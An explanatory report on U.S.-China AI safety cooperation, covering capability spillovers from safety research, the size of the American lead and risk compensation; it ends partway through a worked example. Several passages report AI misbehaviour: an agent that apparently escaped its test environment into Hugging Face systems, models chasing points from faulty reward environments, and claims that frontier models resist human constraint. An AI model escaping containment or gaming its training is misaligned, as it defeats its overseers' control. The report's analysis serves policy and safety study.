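# U.S.-China AI safety cooperation: protecting American industry and avoiding help to China's military

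## What the United States and China want from AI safety cooperation

AI safety cooperation between the United States and China is any joint or parallel effort by the two countries to reduce accidents involving artificial intelligence (AI), its misuse, or loss of control over it. Such cooperation ranges from one government warning the other to shared research. The two countries are far ahead of all others in building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and each treats the other as its chief rival. Supporters of cooperation argue that a dangerous system built in either country threatens both. Opponents answer that much knowledge about safety is dual-use, meaning that it can also make systems more capable and has military as well as commercial uses.

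President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments had by then gone two years without official talks on the subject, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao Qian, 2026). One proposal for the dialogue is an incident channel, which either government could use to warn the other of a serious AI incident.

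### Forms of cooperation

Writers on the subject use "cooperation", "coordination" and "collaboration" loosely. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate meanings. Coordination means that the parties state a shared view or agree on a goal, and then pursue it separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union declared a common intent to steer AI toward beneficial uses but set up no joint work. Collaboration means that the parties do the work together, and the paper's example is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. Cooperation covers both. The distinction matters between rivals because collaboration gives each side some access to the other's methods, staff or data, which coordination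 does not require.

Academics have cooperated the most and governments the least. American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for Americans, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. Companies have a longer and more mixed record. Microsoft opened a research institute in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI everywhere. But American joint ventures of this kind also gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

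Track II dialogue falls between private research and official talks. Experts outside government discuss matters that their governments may later negotiate, but they cannot commit their governments to anything. (If some officials attend, diplomats call the dialogue Track 1.5.) Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held 14 rounds of such talks on AI and security since October 2019. As part of this work, participants wrote down what each side means by common AI terms. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Sun Chenghao writes that scholars and retired officers can use these meetings to work through risk assessment and crisis decisions, and to build a consensus among experts that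 official talks can draw on.

Some exchanges take place in third countries. In May 2026, Singapore convened scientists for a second exchange on AI safety. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists people from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, as well as one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Huawei has been under American export restrictions since 2019. Xiao considers such venues essential because Chinese and American researchers now have few chances to meet directly.

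### Three American aims

American officials want fewer AI catastrophes. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security that address cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use, and promote the testing of frontier models. This aim applies no matter who builds the dangerous system, because an attack on an American power grid does the same damage whether the attacker used an American or a Chinese model.

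They also want American companies to keep a lasting lead. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", and has resisted calls for stricter regulation, arguing that it could let China move ahead. The government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works toward both aims. It tests models for dangerous abilities, and it describes its work as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The White House has also ordered it to assess Chinese models and the state of international competition.

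Finally, they want to avoid helping the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. American controls on advanced chip sales serve this aim as well as the commercial one. So do the checks that universities run on foreign colleagues before working with them, which look for possible military ties and names on sanctions lists. China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to make civilian firms and technology serve the military, and vice versa, so it is hard to be sure that helping a Chinese laboratory won't also help the PLA.

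According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay. He argued that the United States should slow China down and keep its chip restrictions, but added that pacing on a global scale "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Americans who consider these aims compatible still have to persuade China to cooperate while the United States tries to slow it down.

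In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. The tasks included writing exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model "significantly below" the newest leaders in this skill. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

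That collaboration was between allies. If American officials shared the same test with China, a Chinese developer could learn before release that a new model would give any criminal the skills of a professional hacker, and could hold the model back or weaken it. That would reduce the risk of catastrophe for Americans as much as for anyone. This hope is realistic, since *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured the next version's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the model.

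But a test that helps a developer reduce a model's skill can also help the developer improve it. Good test tasks are expensive to design, and developers can readily train models to do well on them, so a Chinese company could use them to catch up in an area where American models are well ahead. A PLA cyber unit could run the same tasks on every Chinese model, pick the one best at cyberattacks and train it further. How much harm either use would do depends on what the Americans share. Describing the method would reveal less than sharing the tasks, and only warning that a certain model is dangerous would reveal even less.

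### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese officials have been preparing for some of the same dangers. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, systems could develop goals that people didn't intend and threaten human survival. The essay also covers nearer dangers: automated attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities during 2026, and military command systems that leave so little time for decisions that an algorithm's error could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan argues that no country can contain such risks alone.

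The editors of a party journal choose what officials across China read as orthodox, although an essay published there is not a policy. Eleven days later, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") reprinted the account of the dangers on its own. The proposed remedies are more cautious than that account. Qing Yuan advises countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive topics, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. None of these addresses the risk of a model escaping control. Xiao would begin with topics closer to that danger, namely cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals and terrorists, which threaten both governments.

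The Chinese government's concern for safety extends to American models. Its national vulnerability database listed what it called a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in Anthropic's model Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then barred its staff from using Claude. Xiao also cites an accident from the summer of 2026, in which an agent built by the American company OpenAI reportedly escaped a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenders contained it with the help of a Chinese model from Z.ai that was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Chinese developers use this to argue for releasing models as open-weight, because security teams can then inspect and adapt them for defence.

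China also wants access to chips and markets. American-led restrictions bar Chinese companies from the most advanced AI chips, and in the summer of 2026 U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI firms. Chinese officials have accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". Qing Yuan argues that repeated unilateral export controls have split the industry's supply chains and eroded the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. Xiao argues that talks would go better if neither government imposed new sanctions or technology restrictions just before them. An American negotiator will see restraint on export controls as a concession that a safety agreement need not include. A Chinese negotiator can reply that it is hard to share warnings with a government that is trying to hold back China's industry.

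Beijing also wants control at home. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it that way. American researchers would recognise all of these measures. In China, however, "controllable" also applies to what a model tells its users: rules in force since 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Qing Yuan counts forged recordings of political leaders and altered historical footage among the dangers of AI, and insists that each state may choose its own form of regulation. A safety agreement would conflict with this aim if it let foreigners judge how China governs speech, but not if it covered only cyberattacks or escaped agents.

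China's last aim is a say in the world's AI rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. A commentary in China-US Focus presents China as a defender of global AI security and denies that it sees itself as a strategic competitor. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes WAICO as a counterweight to American influence over global norms. The two accounts are compatible. A few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan. A government that speaks for the countries left out gains allies, whether or not it is sincere about safety.

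Xiao concedes that, despite these stated aims, Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new dialogue and has left Americans to propose much of it.

### The size of the American lead

How much the United States could lose by cooperating depends partly on how far ahead of China it is in AI. Until the summer of 2026, American policymakers took comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which appeared the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3. More careful measurements show that the lead has shrunk but not vanished, and their results differ because they compare different things.

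The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single scale, described in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*. On that scale, every model at the frontier from 2023 through December 2025, when the data end, was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. For 2026, Epoch AI has a different comparison, between open-weight models and closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters. From January to late May, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average. This is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, since American companies also publish open-weight models and Chinese companies also sell closed ones.

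In spring 2026, CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 through nine tests in cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the tests used questions that developers could not have seen in advance, which makes the result harder to inflate by training on the test and may be one reason CAISI found a wider gap than Epoch did. The estimate predates Kimi K3.

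*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. It takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. China leads among open-weight models. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months behind Kimi.

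Some published figures give the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at about 3% in October. A percentage compares scores on one day and does not show how long the follower needs to make up the difference. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. This 8% difference corresponds to three months of work at the frontier.

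All of these measurements cover models that outsiders can use. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lead inside the laboratories could be longer than the public one. The figures also don't show where Chinese ability comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, Tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they derive from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the derived share is large, Chinese progress would slow whenever American progress did, and a three-month lead would be safer than it looks. If the share is small, a three-month American pause could use up the whole public lead.

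## How safety research can improve a rival's AI, and which topics give away least

If Chinese companies owe part of their progress to American work, shared safety research could add to that progress. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, describes three ways this could happen. Some safety techniques are directly dual-use, because the same training can make a model safer or more capable. Developers could repurpose others, for example by training a model on a test meant to detect danger. And research into how models work has occasionally given engineers ideas for more efficient designs. When work meant to make AI safer also improves what it can do, the improvement is called a capability spillover. Spillovers could occur even if China kept all its promises.

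### Training that makes a model safer or more able

RAND's example of direct dual use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. A model that has already learned to predict text writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. From thousands of these choices, the developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. In the usual formulation, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a two-point advantage means about 88%. The original model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the original model,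 because the model might otherwise drift into nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

RLHF trains a model to give the kinds of answers its raters prefer, whether or not they concern safety. The model becomes safer if raters prefer a refusal when someone asks how to build a bomb, and a better programmer if they prefer code that runs. RAND points out that developers can use RLHF to instil freedom and equality or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. An American team that helped a Chinese one run the procedure more reliably would have no say in which answers the Chinese raters preferred.

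Reinforcement learning has become more important since RAND's commentary appeared. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that this stage of training teaches models to be honest and harmless, and also to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan's figures give an idea of what this stage can add. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists them in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curve and Reveals Three Powerful Internal Models"). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and it was 0.279 for three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. On Anthropic's index of general ability, however, they scored 130, 133 and 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 149.

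This gain shows how much a developer can benefit from running this stage well, but it doesn't measure what RLHF adds by itself, because much of it probably came from tasks with checkable answers rather than from human ratings. Some of the knowledge needed to run the stage well is safety knowledge. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which set tasks and score the model's attempts. Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to chase points, and links some recent misbehaviour to faulty environments. A method for finding such mistakes would help a Chinese company prevent accidents and avoid wasting expensive training on tasks that teach the wrong thing.

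### Turning a test into training material

RAND's example of repurposing is a test of a model's ability to assist cyberattacks. Such a test typically includes a computer system with a weakness, an instruction to break in, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. Reinforcement learning needs the same parts. A developer that obtained the test could have its model attempt each task hundreds of times, use the program to mark the successes, and adjust the model to make the steps behind them more likely. After enough rounds, the model would be better at breaking into those systems, and probably similar ones. The test would also lose its value as a warning, because a high score would no longer show how the model handles systems it wasn't trained on.

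Hacking is unusually easy to train in this way, because an exploit either works or fails. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up on measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes them "natural targets for reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning works less well where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A test of whether a model gives balanced answers about politics would therefore help a rival's training less than a test of whether it can take over a server.

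A rival could also benefit without training on the tasks. Bucknall and colleagues note that a team trying to build a dangerous ability needs to measure its progress, and a good test lets it do so. Evaluators also develop elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best possible performance, because a test that underestimates a dangerous skill is worse than no test. Some of these techniques improve the model in ordinary use. Researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers later built this into the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

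Good tests are also hard to replace. Newsroom America reports that METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. If the same is true of cyberattack tests, a Chinese company couldn't match a good American test just by asking its own models to write one.

A full safety assessment can reveal even more than a test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a laboratory whose AI improves itself could lose control of the process. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, including how serious it thought the risk was, but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing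 confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic considered these cuts necessary for a report that its American competitors would read, so it is unlikely to ask for fewer in an exchange with China.

### From explaining a model to building a cheaper one

Mechanistic interpretability research traces how the parts inside a model produce its answers. Its main purpose is to help people judge whether to trust an advanced system. RAND writes that discoveries from this research have "in a few cases" led to more efficient designs. In one case, Anthropic's work on a mechanism called the induction head helped a Stanford University team improve a cheaper kind of language model.

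Most language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked much of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt to a small circuit that spans two attention layers. The earlier layer labels each token with the token before it. In the later layer, a component called an induction head finds a label that matches the current token and copies the token with that label. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit matches the second "cat" to the first, finds "sat" after it, and makes "sat" a more likely next word. Researchers at Redwood Research, an American AI safety group, tested this account by replacing an induction head's behaviour with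 a simple rule of this kind. The rule recovered about 65% of the performance that the model lost when they removed the head.

The Stanford team was working on state space models, which read a text in order and keep a running memory of fixed size. The memory after token i is x_i = A·x_(i−1) + B·u_i, where u_i is the new token, A determines what the memory keeps, and B determines what it takes in. Attention, the mechanism used in transformers, compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation, while for a state space model the computation little more than doubles. But state space models were worse than transformers at predicting language, and Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

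Fu and colleagues tested small models on a simple version of the task that induction heads perform. Each model read 30 symbols drawn from a set of 20 and had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker. A model with attention was right every time. Two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%, compared with 5% for guessing. The state space models were also worse than attention at remembering which value belonged to which key. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember a token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens from different places in the text.

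They then designed a component, H3, that supplies both. H3 has two memories. One holds the latest tokens, shifting them along one place at each step, and the other can keep an item until the end of the text. Multiplications between them act as gates that control what is stored and released. For example, when "3" comes right after "a", H3 stores the "3" and releases it when "a" appears again. H3 scored 100% on the recall task and 99.8% on the task with keys and values.

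Results on ordinary English also improved. Fu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly a model's uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. H3 scored 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the best earlier state space model and 20.6 for a transformer of the same size. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer with 19.6, and hybrids of this type generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers.

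Interpretability deserves only part of the credit for this. An older state space model reached a perplexity of 19.8 with the same two attention layers, so most of the hybrid's advantage over the transformer came from mixing the two designs. The speed came from how state space models work and from better software for running them. The induction head clearly contributed a diagnosis, and the best measure of its value is the three-point perplexity gap between the older pure model and H3. Designers still use the diagnosis. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025), for example, tests another efficient design on an induction-head task.

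RAND worries that designs like this are no safer than others but help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies under American export controls. The H3 case supports this only in part, because the largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, and gains at that size don't always carry over to larger models. The case also shows how hard it would be to screen research for this kind of spillover. An official who reviewed the induction-head work before publication would have found a description of how existing models behave, but no instructions for building a better one. No agreement with China played any part, since both papers were public and Chinese engineers could read them.

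### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to compare topics before an exchange begins. They consider four risks:

- **Advancing the frontier.** The work could make the world's most capable systems more capable, and so bring dangerous abilities closer for everyone.
- **Differential advantage.** The work could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- **Exposed secrets.** A partner could learn sensitive things about other technology. To estimate what an AI attacker could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
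- **Openings for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly written program, or misuse shared equipment.

For a government that wants to stay ahead, it matters whether an advance helps both countries equally or helps its rival more. An equal gain leaves the American lead as it was, but it also brings both countries closer to systems that neither may be able to control.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, including company safety frameworks and shared definitions of an AI incident. Infrastructure is what safety researchers work with, such as computing clusters and testing software. Evaluations are tests of a system's abilities and safety,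 and the methods for running them. The table gives a grade for each risk in each area, with a brief reason.

| Area | Advancing the frontier | Differential advantage | Exposed secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve it. Partners can avoid work that might uncover new abilities. | Minimal: partners can limit checks to properties that both already know. | Minimal to moderate: checks that use special hardware may require sensitive details, though some designs avoid this. | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a backdoor and fake compliance. Open-source code and rewards for finding flaws reduce the risk. |
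| Protocols | Minimal: they set down existing knowledge. | Minimal: partners can keep to what both know. | Minimal: they draw on widely known practice and can leave out national security. | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though some have used standards to serve their own interests. |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can also help capability research, but aren't critical to it. | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own systems, but partners might notice. | Moderate: building on existing national infrastructure may reveal details of it. | Moderate: a partner could turn computing power to harmful ends or plant a backdoor. |
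| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: tests measure ability, but elicitation techniques may add a little. | Minimal to moderate: elicitation techniques could help a rival get more out of its models. | Moderate: tests of cyber, biological, chemical or nuclear skills contain specialist knowledge. | Minimal to moderate: sharing a test gives little opening. Access to a partner's model gives more, but abuse would probably not go unnoticed. |

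Verification gives away little because it checks a claim that one side has already made. An inspector who confirms how much computing power went into a training run learns nothing about how to train a better model. The parties can also agree beforehand on what inspectors may see. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. Formal verification is riskier. It uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, and it can reveal properties that the system's own developers didn't know about.

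Protocols give away least because they record what both sides already know. A standard for reporting incidents specifies which events count and whom to tell, and neither government needs to describe its models to agree on that. A standard for protecting model weights (the trained parameters) is more sensitive, but it could set general requirements while each company kept its defences secret. Bucknall and colleagues worry most here about political abuse of standards. They say Chinese organisations pushed through telecommunications standards that favoured them and then used trade rules to impose these on foreign companies in China, though they add that such abuse is the exception.

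Each area is broad, so a topic within it can be safer or riskier than its row suggests. Britain's AI Security Institute has published Inspect, a general program for running evaluations. Sharing such a program reveals no secret test tasks. A shared computing cluster belongs to the same row, but a partner could use it to train weapons software. Testing whether a model invents facts requires far less sensitive knowledge than testing whether it can help make a pathogen.

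These grades are qualitative judgements. Bucknall and colleagues reasoned from examples and did not measure how much any past exchange had helped a rival. They also left the benefits to later research, so a low grade means only that a topic gives away little. Such a topic may also do less for safety. A protocol that only records common knowledge may not make anyone much safer, while a riskier joint evaluation might detect a dangerous model before its release.

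Two of RAND's three examples, interpretability and training methods such as RLHF, are also outside the four areas that Bucknall and colleagues graded, although they mention RLHF as a safety technique that improves performance. No grade in the table is worse than moderate, but one might have been if they had included research on how to train models.

### Technical and nontechnical topics

RAND instead suggests that the "safer bet may be avoiding cooperation on technical matters" and lists topics it considers less likely to help Chinese development: frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" that mark when a system's abilities call for greater concern, incident reporting, and practical lessons from running a safety institute. Talks on these topics might still give China the confidence to deploy AI more boldly, but they would avoid the most sensitive technical details.

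RAND's commentary also considers what the United States might learn from China. When it was published, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea. Chinese officials could describe what companies report in practice and what they leave out. The comparison by Bucknall and colleagues does not account for this kind of benefit.

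Bucknall and colleagues agree with most of what RAND recommends, since they count incident standards, safety frameworks and danger thresholds as protocols. They disagree with RAND about verification, which is a technical subject. A government that followed RAND's rule would postpone joint research on how to check the computing power used in training, or at least be wary of it. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the two most suitable areas for cooperation. Two of the paper's co-authors work at RAND, so the disagreement is not between institutions.

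The disagreement is about how well anyone can predict what technical experts will reveal to one another. RAND's rule is simple to apply and leaves a margin for error, since engineers who meet to design a check on AI chips will discuss chips and may reveal too much. Bucknall and colleagues instead ask what a given project needs to disclose, which permits more cooperation but requires someone to examine each project closely. They accept that some checks would require deep knowledge of sensitive hardware, and they would probably agree with RAND about those. But RAND's rule would also exclude useful checks that work without details of the chip.

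Nontechnical topics also tend to become technical when governments try to put them into practice. Suppose the United States and China agreed on a red line for models that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help. They would then have to decide how to tell whether a model had crossed it. If each side used its own test, either could accuse the other of choosing a lenient one. Sharing a test would expose them to the risks in the bottom row of the table. They could start by agreeing only on the wording, but the agreement would be hard to apply without a test.

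### Would Chinese researchers find the same things anyway?

The usual reply to these worries is that China's researchers are good enough to make the same discoveries themselves. RAND accepts much of this, and expects Chinese researchers to eventually find most of what Americans find.

China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers in academic publishing, which would be unlikely if its scientists had little to contribute. Chinese teams also publish on the techniques that worry Americans. When Bucknall and colleagues discuss the capability gains from RLHF, they cite a 2023 paper by Josef Dai, Yaodong Yang and others at Peking University. The co-authorship data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research by country. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the record ends before most of today's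 safety research existed. A paper with Chinese and British co-authors also counts once for each country, so the figures show how often Americans worked with each partner, not how much each contributed.

Counts of co-authored papers also leave out private work, so Bucknall and colleagues can't tell what share of all safety research is public. Chinese researchers can read the published part, so they have little need to rediscover it. Companies guard the rest. AI laboratories usually keep secret even how much computing power their models took to train, and in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Took Less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to Train"), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concedes that disclosing this puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. The argument that Chinese researchers would rediscover the results anyway is therefore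 strongest for academic research, where a government also has least to gain from refusing to cooperate.

Companies' trade secrets have become more valuable. Kaplan writes that better algorithms, rather than more computing power, have driven most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A leaked method could therefore help a company that lacks the biggest computers, and export controls on chips can't stop engineers from revealing one in conversation. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than most of its competitors, so methods may matter somewhat less at other companies, but he too attributes much recent progress to algorithms.

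Finding a method independently also takes computing power, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which of their ideas work. Karthik Tadepalli makes this point in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), using a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tadepalli does not apply the model to China. If a Chinese laboratory had as much research labour as an American one but a quarter of the computing power for experiments, then on this model it would progress at about 54% of the American pace, and a discovery that took the Americans three months would take it about five and a half. The quarter is only an illustration, but a shortage of chips would delay rediscovery, and a shared result would spare a Chinese laboratory experiments for which it has little computing power.

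The same shortage might make the result less useful to the laboratory. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. A company limited to small runs would gain little from learning it. This is less reassuring for the United States because, by Kaplan's figures, a model can reach the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company with enough chips for one run of that size would get most of the benefit, even if it could never have run the experiments behind the method.

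### What a few months are worth

RAND responds to the rediscovery argument that a lead of "even just months" could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories became much faster. Progress has since become much faster. METR measures it by the time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the organisation used to estimate that this length doubled every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that by November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. The best public models had reached 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

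These numbers allow a rough estimate of what a lead is worth. If the time horizon doubles every T months, a developer that is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. At the old rate, a three-month lead meant tasks about 1.3 times as long. At the new rate it means 1.8 times as long, so the leader completes 27-hour tasks when the follower completes 15-hour ones. In spring 2026, CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 trailed American models by eight months. A lead of that length meant tasks 2.2 times as long at the old rate and means 4.7 times as long at the new one.

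The formula is most reliable for software, including hacking, where METR has the most data. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement, and an advantage in coding may not bring an equal advantage in running a company or an army. The formula also describes an entire lead, and no single exchange would give all of that away. For example, sharing one elicitation technique might save a Chinese developer a few weeks on one type of task.

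Other measurements also point to faster progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its index of general ability have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range for capabilities in general as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. METR thinks that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more computing power for its experiments. If METR is right, the laboratory with the best model could extend its lead, because it would also have the best AI help with its research.

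Anthropic's figures also support Raschka's point about models that laboratories keep private. According to 机器之心, a September 2026 model that Anthropic has never released scored 181.8 on the company's index. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on public sale in early December, scored 179.4. Anthropic's researchers were thus at least two months ahead of the company's customers, and of any Chinese company that judged the frontier by what it could buy. Talks between safety researchers who work with unreleased models could give away part of this lead, which Chinese companies can't learn about by testing American products.

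Delaying a rival's safety work also carries a risk. If a few months add so much to what AI systems can do, they add as much to the harm an uncontrolled system could cause. Suppose an American laboratory finds a reliable way to stop agents from escaping their test environments and keeps it secret, and a Chinese laboratory needs three months to find it independently. Until then, the Chinese laboratory will have no reliable way to contain its agents, which at the present pace will be handling tasks 1.8 times as long by the end of the three months.

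## Whether safer AI would lead a rival to take more risks

A Chinese laboratory that received a reliable way to contain its AI agents would have fewer accidents if it kept using them as before, but it might instead trust them with more dangerous work. This would be risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. The classic example is Peltzman's 1975 argument, described in *Notes on risk compensation*, that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

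RAND applies the idea to China, warning that AI "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". People give more important jobs to a system they trust, in the army as well as in industry. RAND fears that China could become a stronger competitor, that its forces could spark a crisis by adopting systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable, and that a catastrophic accident could spread beyond China's borders. American officials had a similar worry when they refused to share safety devices for nuclear weapons with Pakistan.

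China could become a stronger competitor even if the shared technique worked perfectly. Accidents and crises would become more common only if China took on enough new risk to outweigh the safety improvement. RAND does not estimate how likely this is, and it depends on what was holding China back before it had the technique.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer chooses a speed v, which stands for how fast it builds AI and how boldly it uses it. The chance of disaster is k·v²/2, where k is the danger at a given speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the chance. Each unit of speed brings the developer a benefit b, and a disaster causes it a loss of L. The developer picks v to maximise bv − L·k·v²/2. It speeds up until a little more speed would add as much expected loss as benefit, which happens at v = b/(L·k). With b = 1, L = 5 and k = 0.5, the speed is 0.4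 and the chance of disaster is 4%.

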